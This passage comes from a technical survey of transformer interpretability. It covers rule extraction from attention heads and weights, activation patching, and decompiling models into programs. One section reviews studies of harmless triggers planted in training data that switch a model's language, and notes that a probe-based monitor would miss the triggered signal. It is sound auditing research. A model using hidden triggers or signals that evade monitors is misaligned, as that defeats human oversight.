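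The appendix plots the share of features with distractors by layer. The share rises in higher layers, which might explain how it could be low in the first layer but a majority overall. But the appendix gives no overall number, and it uses a slightly different method to choose the starting pair, based on the product of the two scores. It seems safe to conclude that distractors accompany at least a quarter of features in the first layer and become more common in later layers.

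In real text, between 5% and 25% of the passages that matched a skip-gram pattern also contained the distractor, and the output feature was weaker in those passages on average.

For features in the first layer, the researchers also took matching passages and inserted one or more copies of the distractor's most typical token at the start. Each extra copy lowered the average activation further, but the average stayed well above zero. "Unless" is therefore often too strong for these exceptions, and "less often if" would be closer. Any inserted word takes some attention, and Friedman and colleagues do not report a comparison with neutral words, so part of the drop may be unrelated to the distractor's meaning.

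### Counting rules

In the shop example, one "thank" outweighs one "refund", but enough refunds would reverse the result:

| "refund" | "thank" | Other tokens | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | +0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | −0.67 |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | +0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | +0.13 |
| 3 | 0 | 50 | +0.31 |

Friedman and colleagues define a counting rule as one whose output depends on how often a pattern occurs, or on whether it occurs more often than another pattern. For example, one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small tends to activate more strongly when "games" has appeared several times.

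The output is an average, so the exact condition is fairly simple. Group the tokens by kind, and let kind *g* occur $n_g$ times with score $s_g$ and value $v_g$. The output exceeds a threshold θ when

$$\sum_g n_g\, e^{s_g} (v_g - \theta) > 0$$

If θ is 0, neutral tokens drop out of the sum, and the rule compares weighted counts. The apology feature is on if "refund" occurs more than 7.39 times as often as "thank". If the two words had equal attention scores, "refund" would only have to occur more often than "thank".

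If an analyst sets θ at 0.3 to ignore weak activations, each neutral token counts slightly against the feature, so the length of the message matters. In the table, one "refund" is enough among 8 other tokens, but three are needed among 50. The bracket-depth circuit in the weight-sparse code model also depended on length in this way.

This condition is a weighted sum, like the ones that the MofN algorithm sometimes could not simplify. An M-of-N rule counts how many different conditions hold, but these sums also count repetitions of the same condition. The formula assumes that every "refund" has the same score and value, but in a real model both also depend on the token's other features, including its position. For example, a token might attract attention because it is "If" but lose it because it is too far back. Friedman and colleagues leave such interactions to future work.

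### Conditions written by language models

An analyst can also ask a language model to guess the condition from examples. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) did this in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* to predict which tokens attention heads attend to. They gave a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of a head's attention on sample sentences and asked for a Python program that would reproduce the pattern from the text alone. The language model revised each program once after seeing the program's best and worst results. Programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

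They scored each program by how much its predicted attention overlapped with the head's real attention. For every pair of tokens, they took the smaller and the larger of the two values, then divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. The best program for each head had an average overlap of 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B, though an appendix gives lower averages of 61% and 67% for the first two. For 96% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one the language model had written for another head.

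Overlap can be high even when a program misses everything of interest. Hayes and colleagues note that many heads attend mainly to the first token and only occasionally do something else. Suppose a head attends to the first token at 95 of 100 positions, and to a name mentioned earlier at the other five. The program "always attend to the first token" has an overlap of 95/105, or about 90%, but it is wrong at the five positions an auditor would want a rule for. The programs also describe only where a head attends, not what it copies from there, so they cover only part of a detector.

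*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small language for describing autoencoder features. For example, `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` describes a feature that responds to a politician's surname after a title. The language has terms for exact strings, forms of the same word, and categories of meaning. An analyst can put these terms in sequence, offer alternatives, make a term optional, or require a general context such as politics.

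The descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary English ones and much shorter. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 for one of the two English methods. They were also more consistent. When GPT-4o-mini described the same feature five times from different samples, it produced identical descriptions 34% of the time, compared with 12% and 0% for the English methods.

Boggust and colleagues developed the language by surveying thousands of features and adding a term whenever a pattern kept recurring. It has no way to express "not", "more than twice" or "strongly". This may be because the descriptions come only from passages that activate a feature. People can also disagree about what a category includes, such as whether "guitarist" counts as a musician.

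### A predicate for one weight

Python can express exceptions and counts, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used it to describe individual weights. Their test models were the sparse code model of Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model of simple stories from Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers and processed each one in four steps:

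1. Run the model on a body of text, once normally and once with the weight at zero, and measure how much the prediction changes at each token.
2. Take the tokens that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on each side.
3. Show these to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, and collect 100 candidate predicates, which are Python functions that return true or false for a given token.
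4. Score the candidates and keep the best.

For one weight in the code model, the best predicate was `tokens[pos].strip() in ['import', 'from']`, which is true when the current token is one of those two Python keywords.

To score a predicate *f*, the researchers ablate the weight everywhere and then restore it only where *f* is true. Let $CE_0$ be the intact model's loss, $CE_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight ablated everywhere, and $\Delta CE$ the difference between them. $CE_f$ is the loss with the weight restored where *f* is true, and $CE_{\neg f}$ the loss with it restored where *f* is false. Then

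$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{CE_f - CE_0}{\Delta CE}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{CE_{\neg f} - CE_0}{\Delta CE}$$

$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse})$$

Suppose ablating a weight raises the loss from 2.34000 to 2.34040. Restoring the weight only where the predicate is true lowers the loss to 2.34004, so recovery is 1 − 0.00004/0.00040 = 0.9. Restoring it only where the predicate is false lowers the loss to 2.34032, so the inverse is 1 − 0.00032/0.00040 = 0.2. The score is the smaller of recovery (0.9) and 1 minus the inverse (0.8), so it is 0.8, which is above the researchers' threshold of 0.75. For the `import` predicate, recovery was 100% and the inverse was 0%.

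A predicate that is always true would get a perfect score, since it restores the weight everywhere. The researchers therefore reject any predicate that is true at more than half of all tokens. This limit also keeps the score of a random guess to about 0.5 at most, because a predicate that is true at a randomly chosen share *p* of tokens has a recovery of about *p* and an inverse of about 1 − *p*, which gives a score of about *p*.

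Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim intend the inverse to catch predicates that are too broad, but under their formulas it doesn't. For example, a weight might matter only at `import` and `from`, which make up 1% of tokens, while the predicate fires on every lower-case word, or 40% of tokens. Restoring the weight at all lower-case words repairs all of the damage, and restoring it elsewhere repairs none, so the predicate scores 1 even though it is wrong at 39 of every 40 tokens where it fires.

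The inverse adds information only when the effect of a weight at one token reaches other tokens. Otherwise recovery and inverse always add up to 1, and in the published examples they nearly do (0.96 and 0.10, 0.79 and 0.19, 0.27 and 0.73). An auditor should therefore check what share of tokens a predicate covers as well as its score. This test, like Friedman and colleagues', is better at detecting missed cases than false alarms.

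### How many weights pass

A predicate can accidentally fit the text it was derived from, so the researchers rescored each one on new text. The strictest test used ten separate samples. A weight passed if its average score was at least 0.75 and reliably above an uninformative predicate's score.

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code model, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
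| Story model, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Story model, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The relative gap between sparse and dense models grows as the test gets stricter. A conference abstract of this work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the results of the test on a single new sample. The last column is better evidence, because many of the dense models' passes depended on which text the researchers used. In Pythia-70m, only 47% of the variation in scores between weights persisted when the sample changed, compared with 85–90% in the sparse models.

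Some dense weights may fail because they have almost no effect. Very few weights in the dense models changed the loss by 0.0001 or more, and numerical noise can swamp the score when effects are smaller. About a quarter of the sparse models' weights above that level passed the strictest test.

The rates also depend on which language model writes the predicates. Replacing Gemini with other models changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, with stronger models finding more good predicates, although the order of the four test models stayed the same. If one model finds no good predicate for a weight, a stronger one still might.

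Describing when a detector fires may also require a richer language. One weight in the quote-closing circuit makes the code model less likely to close a string too early. When predicates could use only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. With access to the eight previous tokens, the best score rose to 0.83. A fixed window still can't reliably track whether a string is open, because the opening mark may be more than eight tokens back. Most of the predicates were simpler and only checked whether the current token was on a short list.

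Predicates can reveal exceptions missing from a neuron's label. A neuron in the sparse story model looks like a detector for speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 most influential of its 86 input weights. Six raise its activity at speech verbs. Three lower it at verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and one lowers it at "would" and "could", although the predicate for that last weight did not pass. Seven respond to commas and full stops, and the remaining three to narrower patterns. Looking at the weights separately gives the condition "speech verb, but not a verb of thinking", which is better than the label.

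These predicates specify when a weight matters to the model's predictions, which is not quite the same as when the neuron it feeds is active. They don't specify what the weight does then, so they give a rule's condition but not its action.

### What the rule language has to include

At least a quarter of first-layer features have distractors, which a list of skip-gram rules would miss and semantic regexes have no term for, so a language for these conditions needs negation. It also needs counts, because attention adds up repeated matches. It needs thresholds because features vary in strength and a longer text spreads attention more thinly. Finally, to describe the quote-closing weight, it needs a way to refer back to earlier text without a fixed limit.

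A language with all of these can express conditions that nobody would want to read. With a threshold of 0.3, the full condition for the shop's apology feature is:

```
IF      5.17 × (number of "refund") − 70.98 × (number of "thank")
        − 0.3 × (number of other tokens) > 0
THEN    the apology feature is above 0.3
```

Within the range of messages that customers actually send, a plainer version does the same job:

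```
IF      "refund" occurs at least once for every 17 other tokens
AND     "thank" does not occur
THEN    the apology feature is above 0.3
```

The two versions can differ only on messages that contain "refund" five or more times. An analyst who publishes the plain version can state that limit beside it and keep the weighted sum available for checking.

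## How to show that a detector causes the action

Even a perfectly accurate condition for the refund feature would not show that the feature makes the shop's model apologise. Customers who mention refunds are often angry, and the model might respond to the anger through other components. The refund feature would then be active before most apologies without contributing to any of them, and the apologies would continue if an auditor switched it off.

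*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence of association, which comes from observing a running model, from evidence of intervention, which comes from changing something inside it. A description that predicts when a feature is active, however accurate, provides only evidence of association. To get evidence of intervention, an analyst has to test whether the action requires the detector, whether the detector is enough to produce the action, and whether the effect passes through the proposed executor.

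### Swapping activations between paired inputs

Ablation is an imprecise way to test the first point. Setting an attention head's output to zero removes everything it carries, including information unrelated to the rule, and the head may never output zero in normal use. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends a more targeted method in most situations, activation patching, which replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another.

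The two inputs should differ only in what the rule's condition tests. "I want a refund for my order" and "I want a receipt for my order" share their language, length and tone, so a swap between them tests only the difference between "refund" and "receipt". It doesn't test components that treat both messages alike.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the result in logits, the raw token scores that a model converts into probabilities. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their effects on the logits also add, at least roughly. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

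Suppose the analyst measures the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Thanks" and gets these invented results:

| Run | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Refund message | 4.0 |
| Receipt message | 0.0 |
| Refund message, with the feature's value from the receipt message | 1.0 |
| Receipt message, with the feature's value from the refund message | 2.4 |
| The same, with the attention head held at its output for the receipt message | 0.6 |

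The third run tests necessity. Removing the refund signal eliminates 3.0 of the 4.0 points that separate the two messages, or 75%. The fourth run tests sufficiency. Adding the signal to the other message restores 2.4 points, or 60%. The last run tests the route by holding the head fixed. Only 0.6 of those 2.4 points remain, so three quarters of the feature's effect depends on the head. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) calls this measure "routed sufficiency" and uses it to match neurons with the heads they act through.

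Path patching, a related method, lets the swapped value reach only one chosen component. It can distinguish two arrangements that look the same in an ordinary swap. In the first, the detector affects the output only through the head, so the head executes the rule. In the second, the detector affects the output directly, and the head reads the detector and strengthens or weakens the result without executing the rule.

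"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here. The rest of the model keeps running during the swap, so a successful swap does not prove that the chosen components could produce the behaviour by themselves (*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, 2026).

### When necessity and sufficiency disagree

The shop's rule applies when the message contains "refund" and the model is about to write the first word of its reply. If the executor needs both conditions, removing the refund signal at the start of the reply would stop the apology, but adding it in the middle of a reply would do nothing. Necessity tests can therefore identify both conditions in an "and" rule, even when sufficiency tests on one condition at a time have no effect.

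Joining the conditions with "or" reverses this. If either "refund" or "broken" is enough to trigger an apology, removing one signal from a message that contains both changes nothing, but adding either to a neutral message produces an apology. Backup components also hide the effect of removing a component, because they take over when it fails.

A successful swap late in a model identifies a point that the signal passes through, but not where the model recognised the pattern. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Copying the neuron's activity into a run on unrelated text is enough to produce "Prize", because that activity already includes the effect of the head, but copying the head's output alone is not. Necessity tests find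 both the head and the neuron.

Swaps can also mislead an analyst who is looking for an executor. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) examines prompts whose examples contradict each other. Some heads detect the conflict, and later heads resolve it. Replacing the detecting heads' activity with activity from a consistent prompt removes the conflict before the later heads can resolve it. This improves the answer, which makes the detecting heads look as if they had resolved the conflict. The researchers instead used direct attribution to find the heads that resolve it.

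### Triggers and carriers

Direct attribution requires no intervention. It splits the logit of a token *w* into a separate contribution from each component:

$$\text{logit}_w \approx \sum_c y_c^\top u_w$$

Here $y_c$ is the output of component *c* at the last position, and $u_w$ is the vector the model uses to score token *w*. The formula is approximate because of a final rescaling step. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) uses the formula to separate what different words in a prompt contribute through the same attention head.

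The formula covers only a component's direct effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) defines the indirect effect as the rest of the total effect, the part that reaches the output through later layers. A detector that works through an executor has mainly an indirect effect, so direct attribution tends to miss the components that a rule's condition describes. *InversionView* (2024) raises a similar objection, citing heads whose output is used by later heads and doesn't resemble any word.

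*How Alignment Routes* (2026) describes an attention head that directly contributes less than 1% of the output. Swapping its activity still had a larger effect than a control, and knocking it out reduced the contributions of later heads. The paper calls this head a trigger because it causes other components to raise the logit, unlike a carrier, which raises the logit through its own output.

Direct attribution can also credit a component with an effect it doesn't have. In a small four-layer model, *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) found a first-layer head that appeared to favour the right word in certain prompts. The head received about the same credit on unrelated text, because later heads routinely erase what it writes.

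Features from sparse autoencoders show the same division. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. The input score measures how well a feature's associated words match the words that activate it. The output score measures how strongly artificially raising the feature's activation promotes its associated words. Few features scored high on both. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, and output scores were high in the last third.

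One layer-8 feature activated on the word "primary" but had an output score of almost zero. When the researchers raised its activation very strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature therefore affects the output without promoting the word it detects, and discarding it for its low score would mean losing a detector.

The action may also change with the context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many texts and compared the changes in the logits. The direction of the change was rarely consistent, and it varied most for features involved in copying and rule-following, where the right token depends on the prompt. A rule about such a feature needs a variable in its action, as in the rule for the induction circuit.

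### Controls for an intervention

An intervention can also fail to test what the analyst intended. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found a mistake in existing code for ablating heads in GPT-2 small. The code zeroed part of the attention layer's final output, which already mixes all the heads together. On a task that required copying a word from earlier in the text, the results had almost no correlation with those of a correct ablation (0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

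With the mistake fixed, removing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for randomly chosen heads. Huang had selected the five on half of the examples and measured their effect on the other half. But the same removals lowered the log-probability of correct answers to simple sums by about 0.27. In a larger rerun, the difference between the effects on the two tasks was no bigger than removing random heads could plausibly produce. The heads may therefore matter for copying only because they matter for most tasks.

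Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the damage to arithmetic, because GPT-2 small got none of the sums right to begin with.

Rankings also need a baseline, because some heads will always rank at the top when every head is tested. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) applied its importance test at points where a model had nothing to decide, and the test still marked 309 of 1,600 heads as significantly helpful and 282 as significantly harmful.

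### A trigger phrase that switches languages

The developers of Gaperon, a family of French and English language models, planted harmless triggers in its training data. After one phrase of three Latin words, the model switches from English to French, and after another it switches to German. Since the condition and the action are known in advance, researchers can concentrate on what connects them.

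Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 32-layer, 8-billion-parameter model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They replaced the trigger's nine tokens with random noise, then restored parts of the original activity and measured how much of the preference for French came back.

The model assembles the trigger at its last token, mainly in layers 3 to 7. In the layers where the researchers tested attention heads individually, no head restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together restored 20–25%. When they scrambled the trigger's nine tokens, every head's effect fell to nearly zero. A rule that named a single head as the detector would therefore be wrong. It is better to name the signal that these heads build together at the last token.

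The condition is also looser than "the phrase occurs", because the words can mostly be reordered as long as the tokens within each word stay in order. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders, and 70% of the time in the sixth, which completely reverses the words.

The MLP in the last layer is the main carrier of the effect, restoring about 62% of it by itself. Attention in layer 17 restored 22%, but with large variation between prompts, and Kulumba and colleagues could not establish what it does. These percentages are not shares of a whole, because the components act one after another on the same signal and each result includes the effects of earlier components.

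Between these stages, the signal is hard to recognise. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish French from English using a model's activations. In layers 17 to 26, the probes classified triggered text as English, even though replacing the vector at the last token in those layers stopped the switch to French. A monitor that looked for French-like activity would have missed the trigger.

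Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal moves at right angles to the model's usual French–English direction, but the evidence is weak because sentence pairs did not yield a stable French–English direction in those layers.

Researchers can also read a signal without finding evidence that the model uses it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) studies models that change their decisions in response to a cue and then explain those decisions. The researchers could locate and read information about the cue inside the models, but none of their three methods produced evidence, after controls, that the explanations used it. So reading a signal is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that the model uses it.

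The necessity test at the last token locates the signal but doesn't isolate it, because the test replaces the whole vector, including everything else the model needs to choose its next word. In the final layers, this comes close to replacing the prediction itself. Corrupting this position sometimes made the model write nonsense.

The choice of replacement also affected the results. Random noise made the model produce broken text in six of ten cases, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main tests with ordinary English words in place of the trigger. From layer 7 onward, the share of the effect recovered by restoring a signal differed by no more than about three percentage points between the two methods. At layer 3, restoring the last token's vector recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with words, apparently because the noise had disrupted the later heads that complete the assembly.

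### How far the trigger reuses ordinary circuits

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared the heads that respond to triggers with the heads used for language in general, in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They found the trigger heads by swapping average activity from prompts with a real trigger into prompts with a fake Latin phrase of the same length. They found the ordinary language heads by doing the same with French or German text and English text, without any trigger.

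They then took the ten strongest heads from each list and calculated the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Chance would give an index below 0.01. Many of the same heads also mattered for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so the planted triggers did not create those heads.

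The model recognized the trigger early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, while the shared heads are mostly near the top. This suggests that the detector is specific to the trigger but the model already had the executor. An auditor who looked only at the executor could not easily tell a triggered switch from ordinary French, and disabling the executor could damage the model's normal use of French.

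The two studies don't entirely agree about the 8-billion-parameter model. Lasnier and colleagues found strong heads in layers 17, 27 and 30, but Kulumba and colleagues found little positive contribution between layer 8 and the last layer, except in layer 17. The studies used different replacement activity. Outside the early layers, Kulumba and colleagues also mostly tested attention a whole layer at a time, which could hide a single strong head.

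Swapping and ablation also gave different results. Removing the shared heads made all three models worse at predicting German text. It had almost no effect on French in the two larger models, although swapping had identified those heads as important. Lasnier and colleagues think that these models learned several mechanisms for French because they trained on so much of it.

The measure may also be partly responsible, because it averages over a whole passage. After the first few French words, the text itself is enough to predict the language of the next word, so a failure limited to the first word would barely affect the average.

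### A readable program that is not the mechanism

In the trigger studies, the causal signal was hard to read. GPT-2 small provides the reverse, a neuron that is easy to read and has almost no effect. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, describes the model's last MLP layer as a program with 27 named neurons, out of 3,072. Seven "consensus" neurons are active on predictable text. An "exception" neuron, number 2123, is active mostly when they are not. In shortened form, the program is:

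```
IF      neuron 2123 is strongly active
THEN    5 core neurons (2123 among them) favour common words such as "the"
        10 neurons suppress wrong candidates
        5 neurons respond to paragraph and clause boundaries
ELSE    the layer does more harm than good
```

The association behind the condition is strong. In an earlier paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), Balogh found that neuron 2123 was active on 94.7% of tokens where none of the seven consensus neurons was active, and on 0.5% of tokens where all seven were. None of 1,000 random groups of neurons with similar firing rates showed as wide a range.

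But setting neuron 2123 to zero changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by less than 0.1%, and forcing the neuron on for predictable text had no measurable effect. Removing the whole layer, however, raised perplexity by 43% when no consensus neuron was active and by 10% when all seven were. Balogh concludes that the neuron is "diagnostic, not causal" and compares it to a display that counts votes without affecting the election.

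One objection is that other neurons might cover for the missing one, since the five core neurons nearly always fire together. Balogh's ablations of whole groups make this unlikely:

| Neurons set to zero | Share of exception-path output, by size | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 core neurons | 54% | +0.2% |
| 10 suppressing neurons | 23% | +1.3% |
| 5 boundary neurons | 4% | −0.3% |
| All 20 | – | +2.1% |

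The core neurons produce the largest output but have little effect on prediction on average. Removing them raised perplexity by 2.4% when few consensus neurons were active and lowered it by 0.4% when many were. Because an average can hide such differences, an auditor should measure a rule's effect on the inputs where its condition holds. Neuron 2123, however, had a negligible effect at every level of consensus.

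Even together, the 20 neurons account for only a small part of what the layer does. In the earlier paper, removing the entire layer raised perplexity by 16.9%, measured on a larger sample of text. The roughly 3,040 neurons that the program leaves unexplained seem to produce most of the layer's effect.

Whether the program's last line holds depends on the measure used. When all seven consensus neurons are active, the layer lowers the average probability of the correct token by 0.020, which is why Balogh calls it harmful in that case. But removing the layer on those tokens raised perplexity by 10%. Perplexity penalises very low probabilities heavily, so the layer may reduce the model's confidence on easy tokens while preventing worse errors on hard ones.

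The condition needs a more exact threshold, too. Both papers report that neuron 2123 is active on 11.3% of tokens, but the earlier one counts activity above 0.1 and the later one counts activity above 1.0. The later paper gives 70.9% for activity above 0.1. Anyone applying the rule would first have to measure the neuron again.

### Stating what a rule claims

Balogh's program usefully describes how the neurons' activity varies with the text. It could help someone predict when the layer will change the output most, but it would be a poor guide to editing the model. A readable rule can describe a circuit without being its mechanism, so an analyst should state whether each rule is meant as a description or as a mechanism.

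Huang ranks claims about a component on five levels, from weakest to strongest: (1) its activity correlates with a behaviour, (2) the relevant information can be decoded from it, (3) intervening on it changes the behaviour, (4) the change is specific to that behaviour, and (5) the mechanism is explained. Huang places the five copying heads on the third level. The evidence for neuron 2123 reaches no higher than the second. There is a better case for placing the quote-closing rules on the fifth, because Gao and colleagues traced the connections as well as removing the parts.

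With the invented results above, the shop's rule would reach the third level:

```
IF      the customer's message contains "refund"
AND     the model is about to write the first word of its reply
THEN    raise the logit of "Sorry" relative to "Thanks"
CLAIM   intervention effect: removing the feature's signal closes 75% of the gap,
        adding it restores 60%, and three quarters of that depends on the head
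TESTED  on pairs of messages that differ only in "refund" and "receipt"
```

To move up a level, the analyst must show that other features from the same layer have smaller effects and that removing this one does not change unrelated replies. If the claim were only a correlation, an auditor could still use the rule to predict apologies, but would have no reason to expect switching off the feature to prevent them.

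## Joining rules into whole programs

The shop's refund rule covers only one of the many steps that produce a reply. One rule might activate the refund feature when the word "refund" appears, another might use that feature to favour "Sorry", and a third might end the message. To read these rules as a program, an auditor needs to know every intermediate value that one rule writes and another reads. Researchers first worked in the opposite direction, turning written programs into networks.

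### From programs to networks

In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks, introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, summarise how it works. `select` determines which positions attend to which, `aggregate` averages a value over the selected positions, and element-wise operations compute something at each position separately, as an MLP does. A RASP-style version of the shop's condition takes three lines:

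```
is_refund = (token == "refund")                          element-wise
share     = aggregate(select(all positions), is_refund)  attention
condition = (share > 0)                                  element-wise
```

The Tracr compiler converts RASP programs into transformer weights. The resulting networks are good test cases for interpretability methods because researchers know which program each one contains. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two collections for this purpose, one with 86 programs and one with 121 that GPT-4 wrote.

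Smolensky and colleagues did the same for production systems. In their language, PSL, a condition can only require variables to have certain values, and an action can only write values into variables. One compiler turns these productions into instructions for an abstract machine that matches queries to keys and copies values. Another turns the instructions into the weights of an attention-only transformer with all-or-nothing attention.

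Their main test was filling in templates. The prompt pairs "the program was translated by a compiler" with "translated (a compiler, the program)", then gives a new passive sentence to convert in the same way. They also used strings of meaningless symbols so a network could not rely on knowing English. They proved that PSL is Turing-universal, which means it can express any computation.

This work shows what transformers can compute, but not what they learn. Smolensky and colleagues leave open how training could produce such a network, and their transformer differs from the standard design. RASP has the same limitation. Friedman, Wettig and Chen point out that Tracr offers no clear way to convert an arbitrary transformer into a program.

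### Networks trained to be readable

Friedman, Wettig and Chen restricted the network so that anything it learns can be converted into Python code. They call the result a Transformer Program. Each position has a set of named variables instead of a residual stream in which signals overlap. An attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, then writes the result to a new variable. It matches queries to keys with a lookup table and copies the value from the nearest match. Other heads count matches, and the MLPs are also lookup tables.

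Training starts with mixtures of the available options and gradually narrows each one to a single option. The finished network converts directly into Python, and a programmer can step through the code with an ordinary debugger. *Weights to Code* (2026) has the same goal but uses a newer design, the Discrete Transformer.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) retrained Transformer Programs on nine tasks in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* and found that readable code can still be wrong. Their baseline program for addition got 75.12% of the output tokens right but only 2.73% of the complete answers. Changes to the training raised the share of correct complete answers to 76.30%. Sharpening can also lower accuracy. At one point in an addition run, the network with mixed choices got 90.50% of complete answers right, while the program extracted from it got 14.16%.

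Another program labels each number in a list with how often it occurs. It scored 100% on a sample of test lists, but a verifier found that when given seven copies of the number 4, it labels each one six. The code shows that the program counts to seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stops at six because seven was never a correct answer in the training examples. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, and all five answered correctly on all 335,922 possible inputs.

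Other errors were harder to understand. A Transformer Program chooses its answer by adding up weighted scores from its variables, much like the sums MofN sometimes had to keep. In a program that ranks numbers by frequency, a correct count of the 4s lowered the right answer's score by 8.6 and a wrong answer's by only 1.4, which was enough to put the wrong answer ahead. Lee and colleagues could trace this error but did not recover the program's overall method.

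Transformer Programs don't help an auditor whose model someone else has already trained in the ordinary way.

### Translating a trained transformer exactly

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, decompile ordinary trained transformers, recovering a program from each one's weights. They first translate the whole network into a very long program, then cut the program down.

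Their language, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), has two starting variables. `token` records which token is at each position, and `pos` records the position's number. Four operations build on these:

| Operation | Part of the transformer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `select` | query and key matrices | scores each pair of positions, using a table |
| `aggregate` | attention weights | averages a variable over positions, giving more weight to higher scores |
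| `element_wise_op` | MLP | computes a new variable at each position |
| `project` | output matrix | turns a variable into scores for the next token |

Unlike RASP, D-RASP uses a transformer's real attention formula, so a position can attend partly to many others.

The translation works by keeping apart the signals that a transformer adds together. At the first layer, the vector at position *i* is $E t_i + P p_i$, where $t_i$ identifies the token, $p_i$ identifies the position, and the matrices *E* and *P* turn them into vectors. The attention score from position *i* to position *j* therefore splits into four terms:

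$$
\begin{aligned}
(E t_i + P p_i)^\top W_Q^\top W_K (E t_j + P p_j) ={}& t_i^\top (E^\top W_Q^\top W_K E)\, t_j + t_i^\top (E^\top W_Q^\top W_K P)\, p_j \\
&+ p_i^\top (P^\top W_Q^\top W_K E)\, t_j + p_i^\top (P^\top W_Q^\top W_K P)\, p_j
\end{aligned}
$$

Each matrix in brackets becomes the table for one `select` line. Its rows and columns stand for tokens or positions, so a person can read it without first naming the network's internal dimensions. Later layers work the same way, with a separate variable for every path a signal can take through the heads. This avoids the need for a sparse autoencoder and its error term, but the MLP outputs still have no names at this stage.

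One part of the transformer prevents the signals from separating cleanly. Before a component reads the residual stream, layer normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size, and the scaling factor depends on all the signals at once. Huang and colleagues assume that a fixed factor can take its place:

$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \;\;\to\;\; (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta$$

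Here $\bar{x}$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned. The new factor γ′ is the same for every input. Huang and colleagues prove that if this replacement is exact, the D-RASP program computes the same outputs as the transformer. For real models the replacement is at best approximate, so they fit the factors and check whether the model still behaves the same.

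The exact program is far too long to read. In a model with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten if every MLP has a separate function for each of its inputs. The program starts with two variables and has 2,000 by the fourth layer, where each head needs a `select` line for every pair of variables. That layer alone adds about 16 million lines, and the whole program has 16,201,616.

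### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues prune the program much as Gao and colleagues pruned their sparse models, but they learn an on-off switch for each connection instead of each node. A switched-off connection carries a learned constant instead of the real signal. Training keeps the program's output close to the original model's rather than rewarding correct answers.

To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method first prunes whole connections between heads and MLPs, then the separate paths through what remains, and finally the individual `select` terms. During this process, it also fits the fixed factors for layer normalisation and, where possible, splits each MLP into functions of a single input.

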